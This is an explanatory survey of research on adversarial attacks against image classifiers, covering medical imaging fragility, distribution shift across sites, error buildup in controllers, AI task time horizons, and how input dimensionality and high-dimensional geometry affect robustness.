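Medical models could be easier to fool because they may have to change their answer in response to a small difference between images. A breast scan with a small tumour may differ from a healthy scan in only a few places, whereas a photograph of a cat differs from a photograph of a truck almost everywhere.

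In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), Ma, Niu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in photographs of skin. They then attacked the networks by changing each pixel value by at most 1/255, or one brightness step (an L-infinity limit).

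| Images | Accuracy before attack | After a one-step attack | After a 20-step attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retina | 91.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Skin | 87.6% | 30.0% | 0.4% |

Ma and colleagues contrast these results with attacks on natural images (everyday photographs), which they say often need a budget above 8/255. But that figure comes from another paper and describes targeted attacks, in which the attacker must cause one particular wrong answer. The attacks on the medical networks could cause any wrong answer, which is easier.

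Bai and colleagues' ImageNet results are a closer comparison. When an attack could change each pixel by at most about a quarter of a brightness step, the accuracy of their ordinarily trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.9% to 17.8%. At 0.3 steps, the accuracy of the chest X-ray network fell from 94.0% to 0.6%. The medical network still did worse, but the difference is much smaller than comparing 1/255 with 8/255 would imply.

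The medical networks' fragility is more striking because they had only two classes. A model with more classes has more ways to be wrong, so ImageNet's 1,000 categories should make its networks easier to fool. Ma and colleagues saw this effect in chest X-rays. After a one-step attack of 0.3/255, accuracy was 16.3% with two possible findings, 10.1% with three and 3.0% with four. Accuracy before the attack also fell, from 94.0% to 84.3%.

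Ma and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that medical images often have fine biological textures, which can make a network sensitive to changes over a large part of the image. The second, to which they give more weight, is that networks built for large collections of photographs are too complex for simple medical tasks, so the loss rises very steeply when an image changes slightly. Their plots show much steeper losses around medical images than around natural ones, but this doesn't establish that the networks' complexity is the cause. A stronger test would be to train smaller networks on the same scans and check whether they resist attacks better.

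A different explanation concerns the data rather than the network. Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, define a measure called label sharpness, which is high when very similar images have different labels. For images *x* with labels *y* of 0 or 1, they estimate it as

$$\hat K=\max_{j,k}\frac{|y_j-y_k|}{\lVert x_j-x_k\rVert}.$$

The numerator is 1 if two images have different labels and 0 if they have the same label. Label sharpness is therefore 1 divided by the distance between the closest two images with different labels. If that distance falls from 10 to 4, the sharpness rises from 0.1 to 0.25.

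Using 1,000 random images from each dataset, Konz and Mazurowski found a typical sharpness of about 0.00025 for radiology images and 0.0001 for natural images. This means the closest images with different labels were about 2.5 times closer together in the radiology data.

This distance limits how robust a model can be. If a model correctly labels two images from different classes, its decision boundary must cross the straight line between them. At least one of the images is therefore no farther from the boundary than half the distance between the two.

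This limit is too loose to explain the attacks by itself. X-rays of two patients differ by far more than one brightness step per pixel, yet a change of one step per pixel was enough to fool nearly every medical network. The networks' decision boundaries must therefore lie much closer to the images than correct labelling requires.

The experimental evidence is also moderate. Konz and Mazurowski trained six convolutional network designs on seven radiology datasets and four natural ones, then measured how much a one-step attack raised the loss. With an attack budget of 2/255, the correlation between the rise in loss and label sharpness ranged from 0.37 to 0.70 across the designs. Label sharpness therefore accounted for 14% to 49% of the variation, but eleven datasets are too few for a precise estimate.

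They also tested a set of skin images, whose properties often fell between those of radiology images and natural ones. This fits the results of Ma and colleagues, in which the skin network resisted the one-step attack best. The retina network fits less well, because it also used colour photographs but fell to 1.2%.

Sharp labels may harm reliability as well as robustness. Networks for radiology images did much worse on unaltered test images than networks for natural images, even when the training sets had the same size and a similar intrinsic dimension. Konz and Mazurowski attribute part of this gap to label sharpness, but say they can't rule out other causes.

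In credit data, the classes can overlap completely. Two applicants with identical records may differ in whether they repay, because one later falls ill or loses a job. The distance between their records is zero, so label sharpness is infinite, and no model can classify both correctly. This may partly explain why the networks in TabularBench were less than 70% accurate on credit data even before an attack.

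Attacks on medical images are easier to detect than attacks on natural images. Ma and colleagues trained a detector on the classifier's internal values and used ROC-AUC to measure how well it separated attacked images from unaltered ones. It scored above 0.98 against every attack they tried, while they report that detectors for natural images often scored below 0.80 against some attacks. These attacks were designed to fool only the classifier, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool both.

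### How much do the data vary between places?

Hospitals prepare and scan tissue differently, and every wildlife camera has its own background. A model can learn these local features along with the ones that matter. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues collected ten datasets with real variation of this kind in *WILDS* (2020). The table shows seven of them, with scores for models trained in the ordinary way.

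| Data | Difference in the harder test | Score | Comparison score | Score in the harder test |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tissue slides | Different hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Wildlife photographs | Different cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | Accuracy | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Cell images | Different laboratory batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Online comments | Worst demographic group | Accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 |
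| Product reviews | Different users, tenth percentile | Accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Program code | Different code repositories | Accuracy | 75.4 | 67.9 |

Macro F1 gives each species equal weight. For each one, it combines the share of animals that the model finds with the share of its identifications that are right.

The gaps between the two scores can't be used to rank the domains, because the comparison scores measure different things. For satellite and cell images, Koh and colleagues trained a second model partly on data from the new setting and tested both models on the same images, so the gap comes from the missing training data, not from harder test images. For tissue slides, they compared scores on slides from different hospitals, and the new hospital's slides could have been harder. For comments, 92.2% is the average accuracy over everyone and 56.0% is the accuracy for the worst group,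 so a model could have this gap even on data from the setting where it was trained.

The table is also weak evidence of how common such losses are, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which performance fell. They left out several others on which it didn't fall appreciably, including one for recognising objects on the road in different locations and another for judging the sentiment of product reviews across categories and years. A new location or year therefore doesn't necessarily reduce performance.

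Training methods designed for such differences rarely helped. On the tissue slides, three of them had accuracies of 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4% at the new hospital, all below the 70.3% of ordinary training. The exception was the comments, where a method that minimises the loss on the worst-off group raised that group's accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. This method can give more weight to demographic groups in the comments because they also appear in the training data, but it can't do the same for a hospital that is absent from that data.

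Accuracy can differ between hospitals even with the same kind of network. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network trained with the WILDS recipe was 96.6% accurate on held-out image patches from the three hospitals that supplied its training data. Its accuracy was 78.7% at a fourth hospital and 67.3% at a fifth, so a test at a single new hospital can be a poor guide to accuracy at another.

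Pre-training on a wide range of images narrows the gap between familiar and new cameras, but doesn't close it. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that CLIP, a model pre-trained on images with captions, scored 47.2 on familiar cameras and 35.6 on new ones after ordinary further training on the wildlife photographs. The paper's own training method raised these scores to 49.6 and 38.1. Compared with the original WILDS model, both versions scored about the same on familiar cameras and about five to seven points higher on new ones.

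On the satellite images, the same method gave 69.2% average accuracy in the original setting and 42.8% for the worst region in later years. This 26-point gap isn't comparable with the 16 points in WILDS because it combines a change of years with the difference between an average and a minimum. The worst-region accuracy is comparable, and it was about ten points higher than in the original study. According to *WildIng* (2026), CLIP-based models that rely only on visual features also often recognise wildlife poorly in new parts of the world, for instance when they are trained on African photographs and tested on American ones.

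### Do the model's answers affect its later inputs?

A tumour classifier's answer about one slide does not affect the next slide. When a model steers a drone, each command changes the drone's position and what its camera records next, so a small mistake can put the drone in a position that was rare in training, where further mistakes are more likely.

Suppose a controller makes a mistake in 1% of familiar situations and has to act 100 times. If mistakes don't affect later situations, it makes one mistake on average. In the worst case, the first mistake takes it somewhere so unfamiliar that every later action is wrong too. The expected number of wrong actions is then

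$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right)\approx 37.$$

Both controllers have the same error rate in familiar situations, so they would score the same on a test of separate familiar situations. Most real controllers fall between these two cases, because feedback also lets them recover from errors. A drone that drifts to the right can detect the drift and steer back, whereas a classifier labels each image only once.

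The skill a model learns can be narrow. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) describes a drone-racing controller trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The controller outperformed earlier control methods and beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed it after a small change to the track. The National Academies attribute this to training experience that didn't carry over to the new track, and mention similar results in car-racing games.

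Learning by trial and error lets a controller practise recovering from its own mistakes, but only on the tracks it trains on. The altered track probably caused trouble both by presenting unfamiliar views and by letting errors build up, though the case doesn't separate these effects. The National Academies give no lap times for the altered track, so it is unclear how much performance fell. The case does show that beating a champion on one track is not evidence of general flying skill.

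Feedback can also be slow or missing. The credit data in *TabularBench* contain only loans that the lender approved, because nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If a lender uses a model to approve loans and later retrains it on the results, the model's earlier decisions determine which applicants appear in its training data. If the model wrongly rejects one kind of applicant, it may never get the data needed to correct that error.

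### How long and open-ended is the task?

Some AI systems now carry out long tasks, such as finding and fixing a fault in a program, rather than giving one answer at a time. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures this ability with a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. The 80% time horizon is the same measure for a success rate of 80%.

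On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% time horizon of only 27 minutes. The 50% figure may matter more to a user who can check the result and try again. The 80% figure is more useful when failures have serious consequences, though even an 80% success rate is far below what regulators demand of safety-critical equipment.

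One might expect long tasks to be harder simply because they offer more opportunities for a fatal mistake. If the risk of such a mistake were the same in every minute, the probability of completing a task of *t* minutes would be

$$P(t)=0.5^{\,t/289},$$

since 4 hours 49 minutes is 289 minutes. The probability would fall to 80% at about 93 minutes. The measured figure of 27 minutes is much shorter, so accumulating mistakes at a constant rate can't be the whole explanation. Some tasks that take a person less than an hour must be difficult for the model for other reasons. Knowing how long a task takes a person is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will complete it.

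The test can no longer measure newer models reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated that the task length at which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 50% of the time is at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A figure near that limit shows that the model can often complete long tasks of the kind METR uses, but not how much longer the tasks could be or how long a task the model could complete 80% of the time.

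Open-ended tasks are also harder to assess because a request to improve a program, for example, has many acceptable results and many subtly bad ones, while a tumour classifier has one correct answer for each slide. Measuring a time horizon requires a clear test of success, so the result may not apply to work that people can judge only by reading it closely or using it for months.

### How the causes combine

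The table applies these causes to several domains. A dash marks a point on which the studies above offer no evidence.

| Domain | Possible changes to an input | Distance between classes | Variation between places | Effect of answers on later inputs | Length of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | Any pixel can change | Usually large | Large for wildlife cameras and satellite images, small for some road scenes | None for separate images | One answer |
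| Medical images | Any pixel can change | Often small | Large between hospitals in the tissue data | None for separate scans | One answer |
| Credit records | Rules link the inputs | Classes overlap | — | Slow, through the choice of loans | One answer |
| Network traffic | Protocol rules limit changes | — | — | — | One answer |
| Online comments and reviews | — | — | Large between groups of people or users | None for separate texts | One answer |
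| Drone racing | — | — | A small change to the track removed the advantage | Immediate and strong | Many actions in quick succession |
| Software tasks | — | Many acceptable results | — | Strong, since each edit changes the program | Minutes to many hours |

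## Are neural networks easier to fool when they have more inputs?

A colour photograph of 400 by 400 pixels gives a neural network 480,000 input values, 39 times as many as the same photograph at 64 by 64 pixels. An attacker who can change every value slightly has many more changes to combine in the larger photograph. Theory predicts that this makes an untrained network easier to fool, and experiments on trained networks mostly agree. But the effect depends on how the network is trained, and the larger photograph is harder to attack by some measures of an attack.

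### How small changes add up

A linear unit with *d* inputs starts training with random weights whose typical size is usually about 1/√*d*. If each input has a typical size of 1, each product of a weight and an input has a variance of about 1/*d*, and the sum of the *d* products, which is the unit's output, has a variance of about 1. The output's typical size therefore doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

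As with any linear model, an L-infinity attack with a budget of ε can move the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With weights of this typical size, the movement grows as √*d*:

$$\text{change in output}=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|\approx\varepsilon\cdot d\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d}=\varepsilon\sqrt d.$$

An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.01 can move the output by about 0.55 for a 32 by 32 pixel colour image (3,072 inputs) and by about 4.4 for a 256 by 256 pixel one (196,608 inputs). If the sign of the output decides the answer and outputs follow a standard normal distribution, the attacker can reverse about 42% of answers on the small images and practically all on the large ones.

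Random noise of the same size typically moves the output by about 0.01 in both cases, because its changes have random signs and their effects mostly cancel. Extra inputs help only an attacker who can match the sign of each change to the sign of its weight.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) start from this argument in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They use it to correct an earlier prediction by Goodfellow and colleagues that vulnerability would grow in proportion to the number of inputs, *d*. Goodfellow and colleagues had overlooked that typical weights get smaller as *d* grows.

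But extra inputs don't help an attacker with a fixed L2 budget, such as the one in *TabularBench*. The weights have an L2 (Euclidean) length of about 1 whatever the number of inputs, so a change of L2 length *r* moves the output by at most about *r*.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead let the L2 budget grow in proportion to √*d*, which keeps the typical change per value the same. An image's length also grows as √*d*, so the ratio between the length of the image and the length of the change stays the same too. They suggest that this ratio roughly reflects what people can see, although the eye's sensitivity also depends on how fine a pattern is. Under this convention, the power of an L2 attack also grows in proportion to √*d*.

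### From one unit to a deep network

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same growth occurs in deep networks at initialisation, before training begins. The proof covers networks of fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLU units. It assumes that the random weights average zero, are uncorrelated, and have a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to their unit. Training commonly starts with weights chosen this way.

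The proof also assumes that each ReLU blocks half of the signals it receives, regardless of the weights, which is usually a good approximation. Finally, it assumes that every input value has the same pattern of connections to the output. This is almost true of convolutional networks, except near the edges of an image.

The effect of one input value on the output is a sum over all the paths between them. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if a ReLU on the path blocks the signal. Because the weights are uncorrelated, the expected square of the sum is the sum of the paths' expected squares. Each step into a unit with *m* inputs multiplies a path's expected square by 2/*m* for the weight and by 1/2 for the ReLU, for a combined factor of 1/*m*.

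In a network with *d* inputs, one hidden layer of *h* units and one output, each input is connected to the output by *h* paths. Each path's effect has an expected square of 1/*d* × 1/*h*. These add up to 1/*d*, so the typical effect of an input is 1/√*d*, as in the single unit. The number of hidden units cancels out, and it also does so in networks with more layers. Within this class of networks, the architecture therefore doesn't affect how vulnerability grows with input size.

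The proof doesn't cover some common designs. Residual networks such as ResNet-50 have shortcut connections, which don't use random weights. Average pooling, which replaces a block of *m* values with their mean, uses fixed weights of 1/*m*, much smaller than the usual random ones. In theory, if a network shrinks its input only by average pooling, its vulnerability doesn't grow with the number of inputs. In tests on CIFAR-10, trained networks with average pooling were more robust than similar networks without it and about equally accurate. But they were less robust than predicted, because their gradients were about ten times as large after training as at initialisation.

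Starting with smaller weights throughout the network is impractical because the signal would fade from layer to layer and a deep network could not learn.

The proof covers only the gradient, and a network's slope can change before an attack reaches the decision boundary. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) goes further for networks with random weights whose layers become narrower from input to output. It proves that for most such networks, most inputs **x** have an adversarial example within an L2 distance of the order of ‖**x**‖/√*d*, and that gradient descent with small enough steps will find it. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that adversarial examples exist in a wide range of deep networks with random weights, because these networks are very close to linear near an input.

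The distance ‖**x**‖/√*d* is the root-mean-square size of the input values, which stays about the same when someone enlarges a photograph. The L2 length of a successful attack should therefore stay about the same, while the change to each value gets smaller. But all these proofs concern random weights, so they may not hold once training has changed the weights.

### Does the effect survive training?

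To find out, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying each pixel. They trained separate convolutional networks at each size, all with the same number of weights. On larger images, they spaced out the points each filter sampled so that it covered a similar share of the picture.

The enlarged photographs contained no new information, and accuracy was the same at every size. But the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's components, which determines the first-order effect of an L-infinity attack, grew in proportion to √*d*, and vulnerability increased with it. The attacks could change each value by only 0.08% of the pixel range, or about a fifth of a brightness step.

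Copying pixels can make a linear unit easier to fool. Enlarging a photograph from 32 to 256 pixels a side replaces each pixel with 64 copies, and before training, the weight on each copy is typically one eighth the size of the weight on the original pixel. In an unaltered photograph, the copies all have the same value, so their randomly signed weights partly cancel. The sum of these weights is typically eight times the size of one of them, which equals the size of the original weight. An attacker can change each copy in the most harmful direction, so the effects add up to 64 times that of a single weight, or eight times that of the original.

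Ordinary training doesn't correct this in a linear unit. The copies are equal in the training photographs, so each training step changes their 64 weights by the same amount, and the differences between the weights remain. A network could avoid the problem by first averaging each block of copies. It would then be exactly as robust to L-infinity attacks as a network using the original photographs, because no attacker could change a block's average by more than the perturbation budget.

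Adversarial training had an effect like this averaging. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks against larger changes to the images, vulnerability grew less with image size, until it no longer depended on size. Accuracy barely fell until that dependence was almost gone. Adversarially trained networks achieved essentially the same combinations of accuracy and robustness at every input size.

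Real high-resolution photographs are a harder test because neighbouring pixels carry some separate information. The researchers took about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes, at 256 pixels a side, and made smaller versions. With ordinary training, networks were again more vulnerable on larger images. But adversarial training gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the smaller ones. In this experiment, shrinking images was therefore a worse defence than adversarial training at full size.

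The CIFAR-10 experiment also shows that measurements on training images can be misleading. Even without adversarial training, gradients on the training images shrank as training continued and ended up about the same at every image size. Gradients on the test images grew during training and scaled as √*d*. For the largest images, training beyond the point of lowest test loss sometimes improved accuracy but made the networks much more vulnerable.

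### The same photographs at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested a wider range of trained networks. They started with large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. There were three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
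- ResynthDB has 17,411 synthetic images, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

They used four architectures. Three were convolutional networks (MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small and ResNet-50), and the fourth combined CLIP's image transformer, whose weights were fixed, with a small trainable classifier. Each architecture had four versions: one with no defence, one with adversarial training, one that compressed every image as a JPEG before classifying it, and one that first removed noise from the image with another network. They trained each version on three datasets at four image sizes, which made 192 trained networks.

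The attack followed the gradient in small steps and stopped as soon as the network gave a wrong answer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured each change by its mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change in the input values, which range from 0 to 1. Their main result is the MSE enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it originally classified correctly. The table gives this value, in millionths, for the most robust of the 16 networks at each size.

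| Dataset | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels | Total fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| VegSeed | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 | 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 5.6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.08 | 23-fold |

On Food-30 and ResynthDB, every combination of architecture and defence, not just the most robust, took a smaller MSE to fool at 400 pixels than at 64.

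Targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong answer, also became easier as the number of pixels grew. On Food-30, they required an average MSE 3.6 times as large as untargeted attacks at 64 pixels and 2.6 times as large at 400. Measured as change per value, the ratio fell from about 1.9 to 1.6. The ratio also fell on VegSeed, but on ResynthDB it was slightly higher at 400 pixels than at 64. The researchers suggest that the changes on ResynthDB were so small that numerical fluctuations affected the ratio.

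### Smaller changes can have a greater total length

MSE is an average, so a fall in MSE can hide an increase in the total size of the change. For an image with *d* values,

$$\text{typical change per value}=\sqrt{\text{MSE}},\qquad \text{L2 length}=\sqrt{d\times\text{MSE}}.$$

The table applies both formulas to the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Food-30, which was the most robust network at every size.

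| Pixels a side | Input values | MSE (millionths) | Typical change per value | L2 length |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 | 12,288 | 316 | 4.5/255 | 1.97 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 149 | 3.1/255 | 2.71 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 86.5 | 2.4/255 | 4.12 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 56.8 | 1.9/255 | 5.22 |

Fooling the network on a larger photograph takes a smaller typical change per value but a larger overall change, measured by L2 length. An attacker limited to an L2 length of 3 could fool the network on 90% of the photographs at 64 or 128 pixels, but not at 256 or 400. An attacker limited to a typical change of 2/255 per value could reach 90% only at 400 pixels.

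The change per value is probably the better guide to whether a person would notice an attack, because it doesn't automatically increase with the number of pixels. The L2 length is the natural measure for a mathematical guarantee stated in L2 terms.

The √*d* argument predicts a constant L2 length, so the MSE should fall 39-fold between 64 and 400 pixels, because *d* grows 39-fold. On Food-30, the MSE fell by between 4.9-fold and 28-fold across the 16 combinations of architecture and defence. Every network therefore became less vulnerable in L2 terms, and vulnerability to changes per value grew more slowly than the argument predicts.

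ResynthDB gave a different result. The table shows how many times smaller the required MSE was at 400 pixels than at 64.

| Network | No defence | JPEG compression | Noise removal | Adversarial training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MobileNet | 92 | 39 | 64 | 342 |
| ResNet-50 | 132 | 49 | 71 | 235 |
| EfficientNet | 8.4 | 21 | 6.2 | 23 |
| CLIP | 26 | 7.4 | 26 | 26 |

A fall of more than 39-fold in the change per value means that the L2 length also shrank. Without a defence, the length fell from 0.30 to 0.20 for MobileNet and from 0.29 to 0.16 for ResNet-50, so these networks became easier to fool by both measures. EfficientNet and CLIP became easier to fool only when measured by the change per value, so the effect of input size depended heavily on the architecture. The proof by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues applies to untrained networks of a simpler kind, so these results don't contradict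 it, but they do mean that it can't be extended to all trained networks.

The task may explain part of the difference between the datasets. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that input size matters more when a network has to rely on weak cues. An image generator may leave faint traces in fine detail, and shrinking an image removes much of that detail. A network given the image at 400 pixels could learn to use these traces, which an attacker can alter with tiny changes. By contrast, a plate of food remains recognisable from its larger shapes and colours when the image is shrunk.

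Some of the measured changes were too small for an ordinary image file to store, because it rounds each value to a whole brightness step. At 400 pixels, the attack on the undefended MobileNet required a typical change of only 0.07 steps per value. Rounding would erase most of such a change, so changes this small are mainly a threat when an attacker can send unrounded numbers directly to the network.

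### Why adversarial training didn't remove the effect

In the experiment on enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs, robustness no longer depended on image size after adversarial training, but on ResynthDB the largest falls in robustness occurred in adversarially trained networks. These networks were still more robust than undefended ones, but their advantage shrank as the images grew. At 64 pixels, the adversarially trained MobileNet withstood an MSE 9.5 times as large as the undefended one did, but at 400 pixels the ratio was only 2.6.

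The training procedures may explain this. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the same range of per-value budgets at every image size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues stopped each training attack at the first wrong answer and allowed at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If step size means L2 length, as is usual for this kind of attack, no attack could change an image by an L2 distance of more than 2. That is a typical change of 4.6/255 per value at 64 pixels, but only 0.7/255 at 400 pixels. The networks for larger images would then have trained against much smaller changes per value. Repeating the training with the same per-value budget at every size would test this explanation.

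### Is the number of inputs really the cause?

The networks for smaller images had fewer inputs, but they were also usually less accurate on unaltered images. The 90% measure leaves out images that a network already gets wrong, so it uses somewhat different images at each size. The photographs that a network can still recognise at 64 pixels are probably the easier ones, which may also be harder to attack. That would make the networks for small images look more robust than they are.

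Accuracy also matters when choosing an image size. If an attack changes the images only very slightly, a network for large images can give more correct answers than one for small images, because it is more accurate to begin with. This advantage disappears as the attacks become stronger.

The most robust architecture also changed with the task and sometimes with the image size. On VegSeed it was EfficientNet at 64 pixels and ResNet-50 at the larger sizes. On ResynthDB it was MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels, EfficientNet at 256 and CLIP at 400. The totals for these datasets therefore compare the best results of different architectures, unlike the single-network figures, which show the effect of size on a particular design.

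CLIP resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so its transformer receives 150,528 values whether the attacker altered an image of 64 or 400 pixels a side. The required MSE still fell 6.5-fold on Food-30 without a defence, so more inputs to the transformer can't be the cause.

One possible explanation is resizing. When CLIP enlarges an image from 64 to 224 pixels a side, each original pixel spreads over an area of about 12 new pixels. An attacker who alters the image before this step can add only smooth patches, not the fine patterns that might fool the transformer more efficiently. Altering the 400-pixel version gives the attacker much finer control over what the transformer receives.

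*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) tests this more directly. The study used vision transformers to detect unfamiliar images. It enlarged CIFAR photographs from 32 pixels a side to the 224 or 384 that the transformers require. With changes to each value limited to 1/255, the detector was harder to fool when the attacker altered the photograph before enlargement than after. With ordinary interpolation, any allowed change to the small photograph also produces an allowed change to the large one, so an attacker who alters the large one has all the same options and many more. The number of values an attacker controls can therefore affect how easily a network is fooled, even when the network and the photograph stay the same.

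Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues don't establish whether the data or the networks cause the vulnerability, though their measurements of how tightly each class of images clusters cast doubt on one geometric explanation. The enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs are stronger evidence that networks contribute, because copying pixels increased vulnerability without adding detail.

### When larger images are more robust

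Reducing the number of inputs doesn't always make a network harder to fool. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) resized images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They used ordinary training on networks of similar design at each size, then measured what share of the correctly classified images the networks still classified correctly under several kinds of attack.

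Robustness generally declined as images became large, but very small images were also easy to attack, except with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small L2 change. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell at very small sizes, so Sun and colleagues suspect that networks overfit when they have very few inputs. Another possibility is that extreme shrinking makes different classes look alike. A blurred 3 and a blurred 8 may differ in only a few pixels, which would make it hard for any network to distinguish them robustly.

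*On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) tested ImageNet photographs at 56, 112 and 224 pixels a side and also found that larger images may be easier to attack. It didn't test the very small images on which Sun and colleagues saw the opposite trend.

Adversarially trained networks can even benefit from images larger than those they were trained on. Singh and colleagues trained networks on 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photographs and tested them at other sizes without further training. The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem on unaltered images and under attacks with two L-infinity budgets.

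| Pixels a side in the test | Unaltered | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 192 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 29.5% |
| 224 | 75.9% | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| 256 | 76.9% | 57.3% | 31.0% |
| 288 | 77.7% | 57.2% | 29.8% |
| 320 | 77.2% | 56.6% | 27.9% |

Robust accuracy was highest at 256 pixels for both attack budgets (4/255 and 8/255), and every network that Singh and colleagues tested at 4/255 did best at either 256 or 288. Most of the improvement came from higher accuracy on unaltered images. At 4/255, the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack was about 74% at 224, 256 and 288 pixels. At 8/255, it fell from 40% at 224 pixels to 36% at 320, so the extra pixels helped the attacker more when the budget was larger.

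According to the √*d* argument, going from 224 to 288 pixels a side should reduce accuracy as much as raising the budget from 4/255 to about 5.1/255, because it increases √*d* by 29%. At 224 pixels, accuracy was 56.1% with a budget of 4/255 and 43.8% with 6/255, so accuracy at 288 pixels should have been about 49%, but the measured figure was 57.2%.

One likely reason is that Singh and colleagues enlarged the images only for the test. The √*d* argument applies to networks whose starting weights depend on their number of inputs, but this network had the same weights at every size. ConvNeXt also averages its internal values over all positions in the image before it gives an answer. Each position counts for less in a larger image, which can offset the extra pixels that an attacker can change.

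For L2 attacks, Singh and colleagues increased the budget in proportion to the image's side length to keep the allowed change per value the same. They found only marginal gains from larger images.

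## Does high-dimensional geometry make adversarial examples inevitable?

The proofs about random networks leave open whether a better model could avoid adversarial examples. Other theorems apply to every classifier, however it is built or trained. If their assumptions held for photographs, no method could make an image classifier robust at high resolution. The geometry in these proofs is sound, but the assumptions about the data probably do not hold for real images.

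### How volume behaves in high dimensions

On the Earth, the southern hemisphere and a strip reaching 0.1 radians (about 640 kilometres) north of the equator together cover 55% of the surface. In higher dimensions, the same strip covers far more. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use a formula for the share of a sphere of radius 1 that lies farther than ε from one half of it. In a space of *d* dimensions, this share is at most

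$$\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(d-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

With ε = 0.1, the share is at most 5.2% in 500 dimensions and less than one part in seven million in 3,072.

The squares of the *d* coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√*d* in size. In 3,072 dimensions, a random point is typically only 0.018 from the equator, and a step of 0.1 is more than five times that distance.

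The region an attacker needs to reach may have any shape, not just that of a hemisphere. By the isoperimetric inequality, a hemisphere grows least under expansion among all sets that cover at least half the sphere. Any such set is therefore close to almost every point on a high-dimensional sphere, a property called concentration of measure.

Images with pixel values from 0 to 1 lie in a cube rather than on a sphere, but a similar result holds there for L2 distances. At least 99.4% of the cube's volume lies within a distance of 1 of any set that fills half the cube. That distance is short, since two random points in a cube of 3,072 dimensions are typically about 22.6 apart.

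### A bound for every classifier

Shafahi and colleagues turn this into a theorem about adversarial examples:

1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The other answers then fill at least half.
2. By concentration of measure, nearly the whole cube lies within ε of those other answers.
3. The safe points, which the classifier labels correctly and an attacker can't push across the boundary, therefore have a tiny total volume.
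4. If *U* is the peak density of the class, the probability that a member of the class is a safe point is at most *U* times that volume.

An input from the class is thus misclassified, or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

(The theorem as printed has −2π*ε*² in the exponent, a mistake that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct from the proof.)

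If a class's members are spread evenly over the whole cube, *U* = 1, and with ε = 1 the probability is at least 0.993. The number of inputs doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects how small the change looks. A change with an L2 length of 1 typically alters each value by 4.6/255 when there are 3,072 inputs, and by 0.37/255 when there are 480,000.

The strength of the bound depends on *U*. Suppose the members of a class are spread evenly over a smaller cube with sides of 0.9. In 3,072 dimensions this cube has a volume of 0.9³⁰⁷², so *U* is about 10¹⁴⁰. The bound then gives no guarantee for ε below about 10.1, which is a typical change of 46/255 per value.

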